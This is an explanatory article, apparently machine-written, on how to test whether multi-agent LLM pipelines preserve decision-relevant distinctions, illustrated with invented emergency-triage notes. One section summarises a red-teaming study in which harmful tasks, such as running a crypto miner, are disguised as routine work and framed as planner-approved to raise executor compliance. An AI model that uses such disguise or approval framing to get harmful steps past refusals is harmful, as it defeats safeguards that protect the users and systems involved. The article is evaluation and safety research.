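# Testing whether multi-agent LLM systems preserve the distinctions their decisions depend on

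## How information changes as it passes between agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Developers often split a task among several models, or several copies of one model, and give each its own instructions. An *agent* is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a search engine or a database. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses "agent" more narrowly, for a model that directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for a system that follows a path fixed in code. The guide also describes "prompt chaining", in which each model call works on the output of the previous call. A *pipeline* is a chain of this kind, in which agents work in sequence and each uses what earlier agents produced. Each step is a *stage*, with an input and an output that a tester can record. A *handoff* is the message, summary or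 record that one stage passes to the next, and a *trace* is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs in one run.

In emergency triage, for example, a nurse writes a short note when a patient arrives and decides how urgently the patient needs care. Many US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes as a five-level scale from 1 (most acute) to 5 (least acute). Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving care, and level 2 is for patients at high risk. Levels 3 to 5 depend on how many tests and treatments the patient will probably need.

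Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, built a three-agent pipeline and ran it on political claims, film reviews and synthetic triage cases. A *collector* receives the original text and writes a neutral report. An *evaluator* receives only that report and writes an analytical assessment. A *decider* receives only the assessment and assigns a label, which in triage is the urgency level. Everything the decider learns about a patient has therefore been rewritten twice.

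### Two patients, one assessment

Suppose that two patients arrive with these notes, both invented, and that the collector copies each note faithfully.

> **Note A.** A 58-year-old woman has a severe headache that began 40 minutes ago and reached full strength within a minute. She has vomited once and takes warfarin. She is alert, and her blood pressure is 150/88. A doctor must see her before she goes to the waiting room.

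> **Note B.** Woman, 58. Severe headache, built up since yesterday, same as her usual migraines. Vomited once. No regular medicines. Alert, blood pressure 150/88. A doctor may see her early if one is free.

A headache that peaks within a minute can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, makes any bleed more dangerous. A nurse using the index would plausibly put the woman in Note A at level 2 and the woman in Note B at level 3. Now suppose that the evaluator writes this about Note A:

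> Woman, 58, with a recent severe headache and one episode of vomiting. Alert, blood pressure 150/88. Probably migraine. A doctor may see her early.

The assessment reads well and would be a fair account of Note B, but it differs from Note A in four ways that matter.

| Change | Note A | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Takes warfarin | No mention of medicines |
| Merging of two categories | Full strength within a minute | "Recent", which fits a sudden and a gradual onset equally well |
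| Weakening | A doctor *must* see her first | A doctor *may* see her early |
| Unsupported judgment | No diagnosis | "Probably migraine" |

An omission is hard for the next agent to notice because it leaves no mark in the text. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of privacy restrictions in agent handoffs, concerns summaries that keep a private fact but drop the condition on sharing it. The receiving agent then cannot tell that a condition ever applied. Similarly, the decider in the triage pipeline cannot tell that the warfarin was omitted.

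Weakening is hard to detect because the message still mentions the topic. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company document that nobody may send outside the company before a security review. A reviewing agent correctly flags the missing approval. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway. The paper distinguishes *semantic availability* (the information is still there) from *operational preservation* (it still restricts what the next agent may do). A checker that searched the triage assessment for the word "doctor" would find it, but the match would not show whether the instruction still had any force.

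The merged category is even subtler, because "recent" is true of both headaches. "Probably migraine," by contrast, is a judgment the evaluator added. Evaluators always add some judgment because their job is to assess. The patient's history supports this one in Note B, but nothing supports it in Note A, where it gives the decider a reason to choose the lower level.

A case can also lose content without being rewritten. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines the harness, the software around a model that determines which text each call receives. A harness may cut a tool's result to fit a length limit before the model reads it, or drop older parts of a conversation. A useful result is also lost if the agent that computes it does not pass it to the agent that writes the verdict.

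Longer chains of agents also seem to lose more information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports handoff losses in all six models tested, mostly in summaries of summaries. The evaluator's assessment is a summary of a summary whenever the collector has condensed the note. The parallel with triage is only partial, though, because the agents in that study handed over rules they had worked out themselves, which is probably harder than handing over facts from a note.

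### Harmless loss and decision-relevant loss

A *decision-relevant distinction* is a difference between two cases that should lead to different actions. Most of what a summary removes does not affect such distinctions. "Vomited once" and "one episode of vomiting" differ only in wording, and a collector that deletes a repeated blood-pressure reading helps the decider slightly. Even a real difference between patients can be safe to drop. If a third woman had a note identical to Note A except that her headache began 50 minutes ago, she would also belong at level 2, so an assessment that did not distinguish 40 from 50 minutes would do her no harm.

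*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) formalizes this idea. In its model, specialists read local records and send short reports to a coordinator, who must choose a plan. All the states of a record that would produce the same report form a "report cell". The coordinator can guarantee a correct choice without reading anything further if and only if a single action is correct in every state consistent with the reports it has received. In triage, an assessment can cover hundreds of different patients as long as they all belong at the same level. An assessment that covers both Note A and Note B fails the condition because no single level is right for both women.

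Relevance therefore depends on the actions available. If a hospital put levels 2 and 3 into a single queue, confusing these two patients would do no harm at that step. The translation is limited because Ao and colleagues assume accurate reports. An evaluator that writes "probably migraine" without grounds violates this assumption, and the decider may then rule out the true state.

### What a decider cannot get back

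It is tempting to think that a better decider would rescue the patient in Note A. A stronger model knows more medicine. It may well know that a sudden headache in a patient on warfarin is alarming, but this is general knowledge, and what the decider lacks is the particular knowledge that *this* patient has such a headache. Let *Y* be the correct urgency level, *C* the original case note and *M* the message that reaches the decider. If the agents produce *M* from *C* and from no other information about the patient, then

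*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data processing inequality. In words, no rewriting of the note can contain more information about the correct level than the note did.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to LLM agents and add a short argument about errors. Anyone who holds the note could generate a message from it as the pipeline does, then decide from that message as the decider does. So the best rule for deciding from the note makes no more errors than the best rule for deciding from the message.

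The two patients show how severe the limit can be. Suppose that only these two kinds of patient arrive, equally often, and that the evaluator writes the same assessment for both. The note determines the correct level, so it carries one bit of information about it, while the assessment carries zero bits. Whether the decider always answers 2, always answers 3 or tosses a coin, it will be right for half of the patients on average. A designer might reasonably prefer always answering 2 because it is safer, but that policy still doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of patient, and it moves every migraine patient up the queue.

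The inequality sets only an upper limit, and a message can reach it. The message "headache at full strength within a minute, on warfarin, doctor must see first" is much shorter than Note A but keeps what bears on the level. Whether a given pipeline loses anything has to be measured. Fernandez, for example, found that the average texts for different triage levels were 9.1% closer together after the evaluator. Mutual information is also an average over cases, so a distinction that matters for one patient in a thousand contributes very little to it, however grave the consequences for that patient.

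### Why rewriting can still help

In practice, the model making the decision does not extract everything its input contains, so the data processing inequality does not prove that pipelines are a bad idea, although it is sometimes read that way.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces mutual information with a quantity that depends on the reader: how much better the best predictor in a fixed family can predict *Y* with the text than without it. In the paper's example, an encrypted message contains all the Shannon information of the plain one, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of it. Decryption therefore adds a great deal of *usable* information but no Shannon information. A collector that turns three pages of abbreviations into a clean list of symptoms,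 onset and medicines may do something similar for a decider, to a lesser degree.

Long inputs are another reason to rewrite. Tran and Kiela state their result for a single agent with "perfect context utilization". To test what happens without it, they corrupted the input to one model on multi-step questions. The single agent did better than a sequence of agents when 30% of the words were masked or replaced at random, but worse at 70%. This reversal did not appear when they added irrelevant sentences, so the sequence's advantage is not general.

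Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare giving a long task to a single agent with splitting it among several. A single agent makes more errors per step as its record of the task grows. A fresh agent starts with a short summary, which may have lost information. Splitting the task helps when the errors avoided outweigh the information lost at the handoffs. On a task of reconciling a ledger of transactions, they predicted from their measurements that the break-even point would be 10 steps, and the split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They tested only one model on this one task and ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they did not test the break-even point directly. A forty-word triage note is much shorter than these tasks, so the case for summarising it before a decision is weak.

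Letting the decider reopen the note also avoids the limit set by the inequality, because the decider then no longer depends on *M* alone. Ao and colleagues distinguish further calculation on the same reports, which can bring a planner closer to the best decision those reports support, from a new reading of the source, which can change what that best decision is. By the same logic, a critic agent that rereads only the assessment of Note A may correct an error in reasoning but will not discover the warfarin.

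### Prose, fields and hidden states

An *intermediate representation* is whatever carries information about a case from one stage to the next, and it need not be prose. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) compares several ways of assigning an urgency level from a triage record. In one, a model decides directly from the raw record. In another, it first writes a short clinical vignette and decides from that. In a third, it first fills in *structured fields* for the chief complaint, vital signs and physical examination.

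A prose message can hold any information, but also errors, such as a "must" that has become a "may". Structured fields are easier to check, since a program can detect an empty field, but they only have room for what the designer chose in advance. The three fields just named have no obvious place for warfarin. The triage prompt in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) has the model extract onset, medications, vital signs and red-flag symptoms. A form built on that list would have had room for both facts that the evaluator lost from Note A. A form can still hold a wrong or vague entry, such as "onset: recent".

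The remaining option is to skip text. As a model reads, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*, and the model stores some of the results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews systems that pass this internal data directly between agents. The appeal is greater capacity, which Liu puts at no more than about 15 to 17 bits for a single word-piece of text, compared with more than 40,000 for a hidden state, although the larger figure measures raw storage rather than facts about a patient.

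Case information does get through this channel. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave a sending agent made-up facts that the receiving agent needed to answer a four-way multiple-choice question. The main model they tested scored 100% with the sender's cache and 23–25% with a cache from irrelevant facts, about what guessing would give. The data processing inequality applies here as it does to prose, because the sender computes its cache from the same input. But a tester who could notice that the warfarin is missing from a written assessment can't check a cache by reading it.

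### Who sees the original

The triage pipeline is fragile because its decider reads only the assessment, a design choice that other multi-agent layouts do not share. In a *debate*, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a standard version in which the prompt for every round includes the original question along with the earlier answers and reasoning. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language technology in emergency departments, mentions a triage system of this kind, in which several model "experts" discuss a case until they converge. If one expert left out the warfarin, another with access to the note could still raise it.

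*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares debate and two other group methods with a plain majority vote that uses the same amount of computation. None of the three beat the vote on six benchmarks where every agent could see all the evidence. The paper's explanation is that when agents share the same evidence, a message mostly repeats what its reader already knows. On one set of hard science questions, confident agents also outvoted the one that was right. Groups did better than the vote when the answer was scattered across a collection of documents too large for any agent to read in full, but agents must then rely on each other's summaries. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes subagents that search in parallel and condense their findings for a lead agent. Like the triage decider, the lead agent has only a summary of any page that only a subagent has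 opened.

Agents in systems with the same layout name, such as "chain" or "handoff", can see different information. In the chain tested in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent reads the answers of all the agents before it, whereas Fernandez's decider reads only the last one. In the toolkit documented in OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent that takes over a task sees the entire previous conversation unless a developer adds a filter. With that default, the decider would still see Note A, including the mention of warfarin. A filter that passed on only the evaluator's last message would remove the note, even if the agents and their instructions stayed the same.

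## What tests of final outputs, traces and single agents miss

Developers usually test a pipeline by comparing its final answers with known correct answers, reading its traces, or testing each model before connecting it to the others. All three methods find faults, but a pipeline could pass all three while its evaluator writes the same assessment for a woman with a possible brain bleed and a woman with a migraine.

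### Final outputs

To score final outputs, a tester needs only a set of cases with known correct answers. The method works for any design, including one whose internal messages the tester cannot see, and it directly measures the decisions that affect the patient. If a new instruction to the evaluator sent 200 more patients in every 1,000 to the wrong queue, the score would show it immediately. The score is much less sensitive to errors in a small class of cases.

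In an invented example, 1,000 patients pass through the triage pipeline, and ten of them belong at level 1, the most urgent. At first the pipeline assigns 850 patients correctly, including nine of these ten. A developer then edits the evaluator's instructions, and the new assessments no longer distinguish level 1 from level 2. The nine patients whom the decider had placed at level 1 now go to level 2, and nothing else changes.

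| True level | Patients | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 190 | 160 | 160 |
| 3 | 450 | 390 | 390 |
| 4 | 250 | 211 | 211 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 841 |

Accuracy falls from 85.0% to 84.1%. Losing level 1 could never lower accuracy by more than one percentage point, because only ten patients belong there. *Sensitivity* to level 1, the share of level 1 patients the pipeline places at level 1, falls from 90% to zero.

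A tester could easily take the 0.9-point drop for noise. An accuracy measured on 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so two versions tested on different patients will often differ by this much. Running both versions on the same patients instead would reveal nine changed answers, all for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all nine would go the same way only about once in 256 trials.

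If the decider instead placed all 200 patients from levels 1 and 2 at level 1, no emergency would wait, but 190 patients would go to the front of the queue unnecessarily. Accuracy would fall by about 16 points, even though this merge is the safer one, while the more dangerous merge barely lowers it.

Reporting sensitivity for each level solves this problem. Even a plain average of the five sensitivities would fall from 85% to 67% after the edit. But scores for each label cannot show the loss of a distinction that the labels do not record, such as a difference between two level 2 patients who need different tests. They also do not show which stage failed. A correct decision does not prove that the earlier stages worked, because an acceptable action can follow a damaged handoff, just as a correctly formatted answer can rest on poor evidence.

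Changes inside a pipeline can also cancel each other out. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a *planner* turns a request into steps and an *executor* carries them out. The researchers wrote 30 harmful tasks in two versions, one explicit and one disguised as routine work. For example, "Download and run crypto miner" became "Install benchmark tool for capacity planning". They sent the tasks to the executor by five routes, three times each, and a separate model judged whether the executor complied. The planner was Claude Haiku 4.5 for both executors shown here.

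| Wording of the task | Passes through the planner | Executor told that the planner approved it | GPT-4o-mini complied | Gemini 2.5 Flash complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | No | No | 43.3% | 8.9% |
| Disguised | No | No | 64.4% | 23.3% |
| Disguised | Yes | No | 41.1% | 27.8% |
| Explicit | Yes | Yes | 31.1% | 37.8% |
| Disguised | Yes | Yes | 43.3% | 38.9% |

A conventional comparison would use only the explicit request sent straight to the executor and the disguised request sent through the full pipeline. GPT-4o-mini's compliance rate is 43.3% in both cases, so a tester would conclude that the pipeline makes no difference. Testing the intermediate conditions reveals three changes that cancel out. Disguising the task raised compliance by 21 percentage points, passing it through the planner lowered compliance by 23, and announcing the planner's approval raised it by 2.

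Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's protective effect mainly to refusal. On a subset of the explicit tasks, GPT-4o-mini complied 6.3% of the time when the planner had refused and 78.6% when it had produced steps. But the 23-point drop was on disguised tasks, and the planner refused only 8.9% of those, compared with 46.7% of the explicit ones. Refusal can therefore account for at most about nine of the 23 points. Something else in the planner's output, perhaps added warnings or more revealing wording, must explain the rest.

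The evidence for the effects of the separate changes is uneven. With 30 tasks, none of the twelve contrasts across four executors stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues then added 84 tasks adapted from published benchmarks. In the combined set, disguise raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, all statistically significant increases, but had almost no effect on Claude. The cancellation also recurred on a smaller scale in the 84 new tasks alone, where disguise raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance by 11 points and the full pipeline raised it by only 2.

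The result also depends on the judge. On a sample of GPT-4o-mini's outputs, the effect of disguise was +27 points with the original judge, +23 with a Gemini judge and −3 with a Claude judge. There is also some doubt about what the disguised tasks measure, because no person checked that each one still asked for the same harmful result. For example, "Install benchmark tool for capacity planning" doesn't mention mining cryptocurrency. An executor that receives only this instruction may be as cautious as before but lack the fact that made the request harmful, just as the triage decider doesn't know about the warfarin.

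A score already at its maximum cannot rise when a system improves, and it may not fall when the system is moderately damaged. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. All 125 groups found at least one of the three errors planted in a software review. In a separate discussion of an ethical dilemma, groups with a hidden coordinator scored higher on a "dissociation index". Fukui concludes that hidden coordination distorts agents' internal states in ways that tests of output cannot detect.

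The index is computed from text that the agents wrote, not from a model's hidden states. It combines the share of an agent's actions that are private monologue with a count of protective words, and subtracts a count of sexual words. The largest difference was between the coordinator and the other agents, with monologue making up 44% of the coordinator's actions and 11% of theirs. But the coordinator's instructions said that members could not directly see its statements, which is reason enough to write privately. The two measurements also came from different tasks, and the keyword scoring used for the software review registered hits in all 60 groups that reviewed an error-free document. The experiment shows that a score at its ceiling is uninformative, but provides weak evidence of hidden damage.

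### Traces

A trace records each stage, so a tester can compare Note A with the evaluator's assessment and see that the warfarin is missing. Reading thousands of traces this way is slow, so researchers compile a *failure taxonomy*, a list of named faults with definitions, and ask people or a model to mark which faults occur in each trace. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known general taxonomy. The paper used grounded theory, in which researchers read material without fixed categories and name the patterns that recur.

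In *MedAgentAudit*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of failures in medical multi-agent systems, because general taxonomies do not cover problems such as misread scans. They ran six systems on six sets of medical questions, three with text only and three with images, and collected 3,600 logs. GPT-5.2 read 720 of the logs and proposed labels for the faults it found. Two clinical experts consolidated the labels into ten failure modes. Two experts then independently labelled another 360 logs and found no other types of fault.

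In the main audit, Gu and colleagues ran each of the six systems with four models on 100 questions from each set, for a total of 14,400 cases. A separate model, Gemini-3-Flash, checked each run at fixed steps without altering it and answered yes or no for each relevant failure mode. The rates below are shares of audited cases unless the table states otherwise.

| Failure mode | Rate |
|---|---|
| Agents answer without using the image or other required input | 4.6% |
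| Assigned roles do not suit the question (share of role assignments) | 22.7% |
| An agent contributes no specialist knowledge | 42.7% |
| Agents repeat their initial views | 98.4% |
| Conflicts between agents remain unresolved | 9.3% |
| The summary or decision drops a correct minority view | 5.1% |
| An agent's role counts as sufficient evidence | 28.8% |
| Agents agree on an answer for incompatible reasons, and nobody resolves this | 5.5% |
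| The system contradicts itself between rounds (where comparison is possible) | 18.5% |

The remaining mode, invented facts about the case, was more common than ignoring the required input.

Some of these faults would not show in the final answers. In one case, three specialists chose the same option but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their reports described the differences as a matter of terminology. A test of outputs would have shown only that the specialists agreed. In another case, an agent acting as a radiologist noticed enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the summary kept the majority's view that the ventricles were normal.

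A fault present in 98% of cases cannot distinguish good runs from bad ones, and an agent that repeats a correct view may do no harm. The rise in conflicts over time is partly a selection effect. In a system called MedAgents, unresolved conflicts rose from 4.7% of audited steps in the first review to 76.4% in the second round of analysis, but MedAgents stops when its agents agree, so only disputed cases reach a second round.

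Gu and colleagues validated the auditor on 400 of its judgments, 20 positive and 20 negative for each failure mode. Three clinical experts reviewed each one without knowing the auditor's decision, and their majority view was taken as correct. This is a sensible way to check whether the auditor's positive judgments are right, but it can greatly overstate the share of faults the auditor catches, because negative judgments may vastly outnumber positive ones in the full set.

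Suppose an auditor flags 500 of 10,000 steps for a fault. Experts check 20 flagged steps and 20 unflagged ones, and find the fault in 19 of the flagged steps and one of the unflagged. The auditor therefore caught 19 of the 20 faults in the sample, or 95%. At the same rates, the full set has about 475 faults among the 500 flagged steps and another 475 among the 9,500 unflagged steps, so the auditor caught only about half. To estimate the share of faults caught, a tester must weight the two groups by their sizes in the full set.

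Even a perfect auditor checks only for the failures on its list, and none of the ten modes in *MedAgentAudit* is the plain omission of a case fact in a handoff. The closest mode concerns a minority view that an agent has already expressed. In the triage pipeline, the assessment leaves out the patient's warfarin, so the decider never receives that fact and no agent disagrees about it. An auditor looking for conflicts, invented facts or neglected opinions has no reason to flag the case.

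An earlier version of the study did measure omissions. Agents extracted facts from the case, an auditor selected those necessary for a correct diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether later steps retained them. In that version, loss of key correct information made up only 1.7% of the failures that human annotators labelled. Tracking specific facts improves on using a general list of faults, but this method starts with facts that the agents themselves extracted. If the collector had already dropped the warfarin, it would never have been tracked, and the check would have missed the omission. A tester can avoid this by drawing up the list of facts from the original notes before any agent reads them.

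Even with a better list of facts, an auditor who reads one trace at a time can miss distinctions lost between cases. The phrase "recent severe headache" is true of both Note A and Note B, so an auditor who reads either case alone may reasonably accept it as a summary. The problem is that two patients who need different levels of care now have the same description. An auditor with a precise question, such as whether the onset was sudden, could catch this, but only if somebody already knew that the difference mattered. Likewise, no single trace contains the contraction that Fernandez measured between triage levels, because it is a property of a whole collection of assessments.

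### Single agents

A test of a single model takes the fewest resources of the three and is the easiest to repeat. It also rules out models that lack a necessary skill, since a decider that cannot assign the right level from Note A is unlikely to do so from a summary. But the test gives the model inputs it may never receive in the pipeline. If a decider reads Note A and correctly chooses level 2, it has shown medical competence, but the test doesn't show whether it would choose level 2 when the pipeline gives it "probably migraine" instead.

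Testing models alone can therefore lead a developer to choose the one that complies with more harmful requests in a pipeline. Among the four executors that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini complied least often with explicit harmful requests sent directly, at 8.9%. In the full pipeline with disguised requests, it complied 38.9% of the time, the largest increase of the four. When Gemini was both planner and executor, the figure was 75.6%. Claude's compliance fell from 17.8% on direct requests to 8.9% in the pipeline, though with GPT-4o-mini as its planner.

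A group's answers can differ from those its members give alone, even when every member sees every message. *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to rate their agreement with 90 moral statements on a seven-point scale, first alone and then in groups of six that discussed each statement for four rounds. For most models, the ratings given alone did not significantly predict, in the statistical sense, the ratings of a group of copies of the same model. Groups tended to move toward the ends of the scale, as if agreement strengthened each agent's position. Because all the agents could read the same conversation, the study concerns social influence more than lost information, which makes it less relevant to a pipeline such as the triage one.

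The most extensive comparison is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). A *scaffold* is a program that organises one or more calls to a model, for example by having a second call check the first. Gringras tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's opinion to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers.

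| Way of answering | What happens | Answers scored as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call answers the question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second agent reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, workers answer the parts, and a final call combines them | 68.6% |

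On average, ReAct and the critic scored within two points of direct prompting, a margin Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points. Most questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split one into parts, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original inputs contained options, but at most five inputs at any worker position did. The workers therefore usually answered without seeing the choices, and the final call had to turn their answers into a letter.

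Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5-point loss. The restored version also told workers to consider the options, so it does not fully isolate their effect. Length of reasoning does not seem to explain the fall, because asking the models to reason at length in a single call changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. The score fell even though the final call in map-reduce could read the complete original question, including the options. A decider with access to the original is no longer limited in theory to the information other agents pass on, but it may still rely on their weaker answers.

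These results are also evidence against distrusting multi-agent systems in general. In most comparisons, the format of the question mattered more than the scaffold. When Gringras removed the answer options from otherwise identical questions so that models answered freely, the sycophancy score improved by 19.6 points and the bias and truthfulness scores by about 5. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the free ones, so some of the difference may come from scoring. In the same experiment, adding agents did little harm on average when each worker received the complete question. A version of map-reduce that worked this way produced 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 with multiple-choice questions, exactly as many as direct prompting, and 837 with free answers, compared with 843 for direct prompting.

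An average over models can still fail to predict how a scaffold will affect the model a developer uses. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold changed the overall score by only 0.4 points. Yet on those same questions, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

The closest parallel to the merged triage levels is in the results for the critic scaffold, whose average effect was negligible. Each question in the bias benchmark, BBQ, comes with a short passage about people from different social groups. If the passage doesn't give the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell. With a critic looking for bias, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions whose passage didn't give the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on those whose passage did. Gringras could find this loss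 because BBQ labels each question by whether its passage contains the answer.

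## Choosing the distinctions and building the test cases

Few pipelines come with ready-made labels like BBQ's, so before running anything, a tester has to list which differences between cases the pipeline must keep and which it should ignore. This list is the *specification*, and the tester builds the test cases from it.

### Writing the specification

The easiest place to start is the end of the pipeline, with the actions the decider can take. In triage, these are the five levels. For each pair of neighbouring levels, a clinician can then say what separates them, for example what would have to be true of a level 3 patient for her to belong at level 2. Starting from the notes instead tends to produce a list of everything a note might mention.

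Han, Young and colleagues (2026) offer the most explicit template in *PSEBench*. They study a different kind of triage, in which hospital staff decide whether Minnesota requires hospitals to report a safety incident. For each clause of the policy, they made "clause cards". A card gives a verdict, the conditions that are necessary and jointly sufficient for it, the concrete facts that establish each condition, and the policy passages behind it. A language model drafted the cards and people audited them. Requiring the conditions to be jointly sufficient is the useful part, because a card that fails this requirement has left out some fact that can change the verdict.

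The Emergency Severity Index leaves more to judgment than a reporting law does, so clinicians would have to supply many of the conditions. A made-up specification for the two headache patients might include these entries.

| Difference between two patients | Effect | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Headache at full strength within a minute, or built up over a day | Level 2 or level 3 | A possible brain bleed waits |
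| Severe headache with warfarin, or without | Level 2 or level 3 | A possible brain bleed waits |
| A doctor *must* see her first, or *may* see her early | The next agent may not send her to the waiting room, or it may | Nobody carries out the nurse's instruction |
| Headache began 40 or 50 minutes ago | None | None, if the pipeline merges them |
| Same note, different name | None | Unequal care, if the level changes |

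The nurse's instruction has its own row because handoffs seem to lose conditions more easily than facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, agents had to compress a handoff to 25 words. In each of three models, the odds that a restriction on sharing disappeared completely were about four times the odds for an ordinary fact. The estimates are imprecise (for GPT-5-mini, the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 11), and they don't count restrictions that survived in a weaker form. But a specification that listed only medical facts would still leave out the content most at risk. The row also states what the next agent may no longer do, so a tester can check more than whether the word "doctor" appears.

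The harm from each error matters because the two ways of confusing a pair of levels are rarely equally bad. Suppose clinicians judge that leaving a level 2 patient at level 3 does ten times the harm of the reverse. A decider that can't tell the two apart should then choose level 2 whenever the chance that the patient belongs there exceeds one in eleven. If both kinds of patient are equally common, and one unit is the harm of placing a level 3 patient at level 2, always choosing level 3 causes an average of five units of harm per patient. Always choosing level 2 causes half a unit, which is the least harm possible without the distinction.

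The ratio of ten is a judgment about whose waiting matters more, and a developer shouldn't make it alone. Emergency doctors and nurses can estimate the harm to a patient, while hospital managers know how a longer queue affects everyone else. A named person needs the authority to settle disagreements, and should settle them before the results are in. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies), likewise tells evaluators to state what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.

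### Differences that should have no effect

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes a list of this kind for children's emergency care. Race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change the triage level when the clinical picture stays the same. An ambulance crew's advance warning, a recent hospital stay or concerns about safety at home may sometimes be relevant to urgency, so the researchers analysed these separately and did not count every change in level as bias.

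Their prompt shows how easily an instruction can differ from the specification. It told the models to disregard prior hospitalization and domestic safety unless the note explicitly linked them to urgency. A model that raised a recently discharged child's urgency by one level might therefore have violated the prompt while doing what a clinician would want.

Whether a fact is irrelevant also depends on the decision. A patient's need for an interpreter should not affect her level, but somebody has to call the interpreter. The handoff should therefore keep this fact, even though the decider should ignore it when choosing the level.

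Writing style belongs on the list too. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models and physicians made three yes-or-no decisions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to see a clinician in person, and whether to order a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the descriptions were more emotional and colloquial, its accuracy fell by about ten points.

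### Usefulness depends on the decision

Checking that handoffs are accurate and not too short is no substitute for the specification. Ao and colleagues show why in the October 2026 version of their paper. In their example, a service centre has room for eleven of its twelve appointments, so it needs an outside provider for one of them. Each appointment has a record of which providers could take it. A specialist reads the record and sends the coordinator a single yes or no, which can report either whether one particular provider is free or whether any provider is.

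Both reports are true and equally short. If the coordinator learns that a particular provider is free, it can complete the plan immediately, but if it learns only that some provider is free, it must still open the record to find a name. When the answer is no, the report about any provider is more useful because it rules out the appointment, whereas knowing that one provider is busy leaves open whether the others are free.

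One of the paper's theorems can be used to quantify the difference. Suppose there are 100 appointments and room for 99. Each appointment has a 10% chance of having an outside provider, who is equally likely to be any of 100 people. The coordinator can complete the plan immediately about 10% of the time if every specialist reports on one named provider, but almost never if they report on "any provider". However, to get every case right after the named-provider reports, the coordinator must open 9.1 records on average and 100 in the worst case. It never has to open more than one after the "any provider" reports. Scoring only immediate answers would therefore favor the named-provider reports, even though they leave the coordinator about nine times as many records to open on average.

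Ao and colleagues also separate two reasons why a planner makes mistakes. Let *H* be everything the planner has in front of it: the request, the reports and the replies to any further questions. Its error rate is

*V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*).

The first term is the error rate of the best possible planner with the same information:

*V*(*H*) = E[1 − max P(*a* is correct | *H*)],

where the maximum is over the available actions *a*, and E is the average over cases. The second term, *e*(*H*), is whatever the actual planner adds by using its information badly.

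When the evaluator writes the same assessment for two equally common kinds of patient, as in the earlier example, *V*(*H*) is 50%. A decider that always answered level 4 would be wrong every time, so its *e*(*H*) would be another 50%. A better prompt or a second opinion on the same assessment can remove *e*(*H*) but not *V*(*H*).

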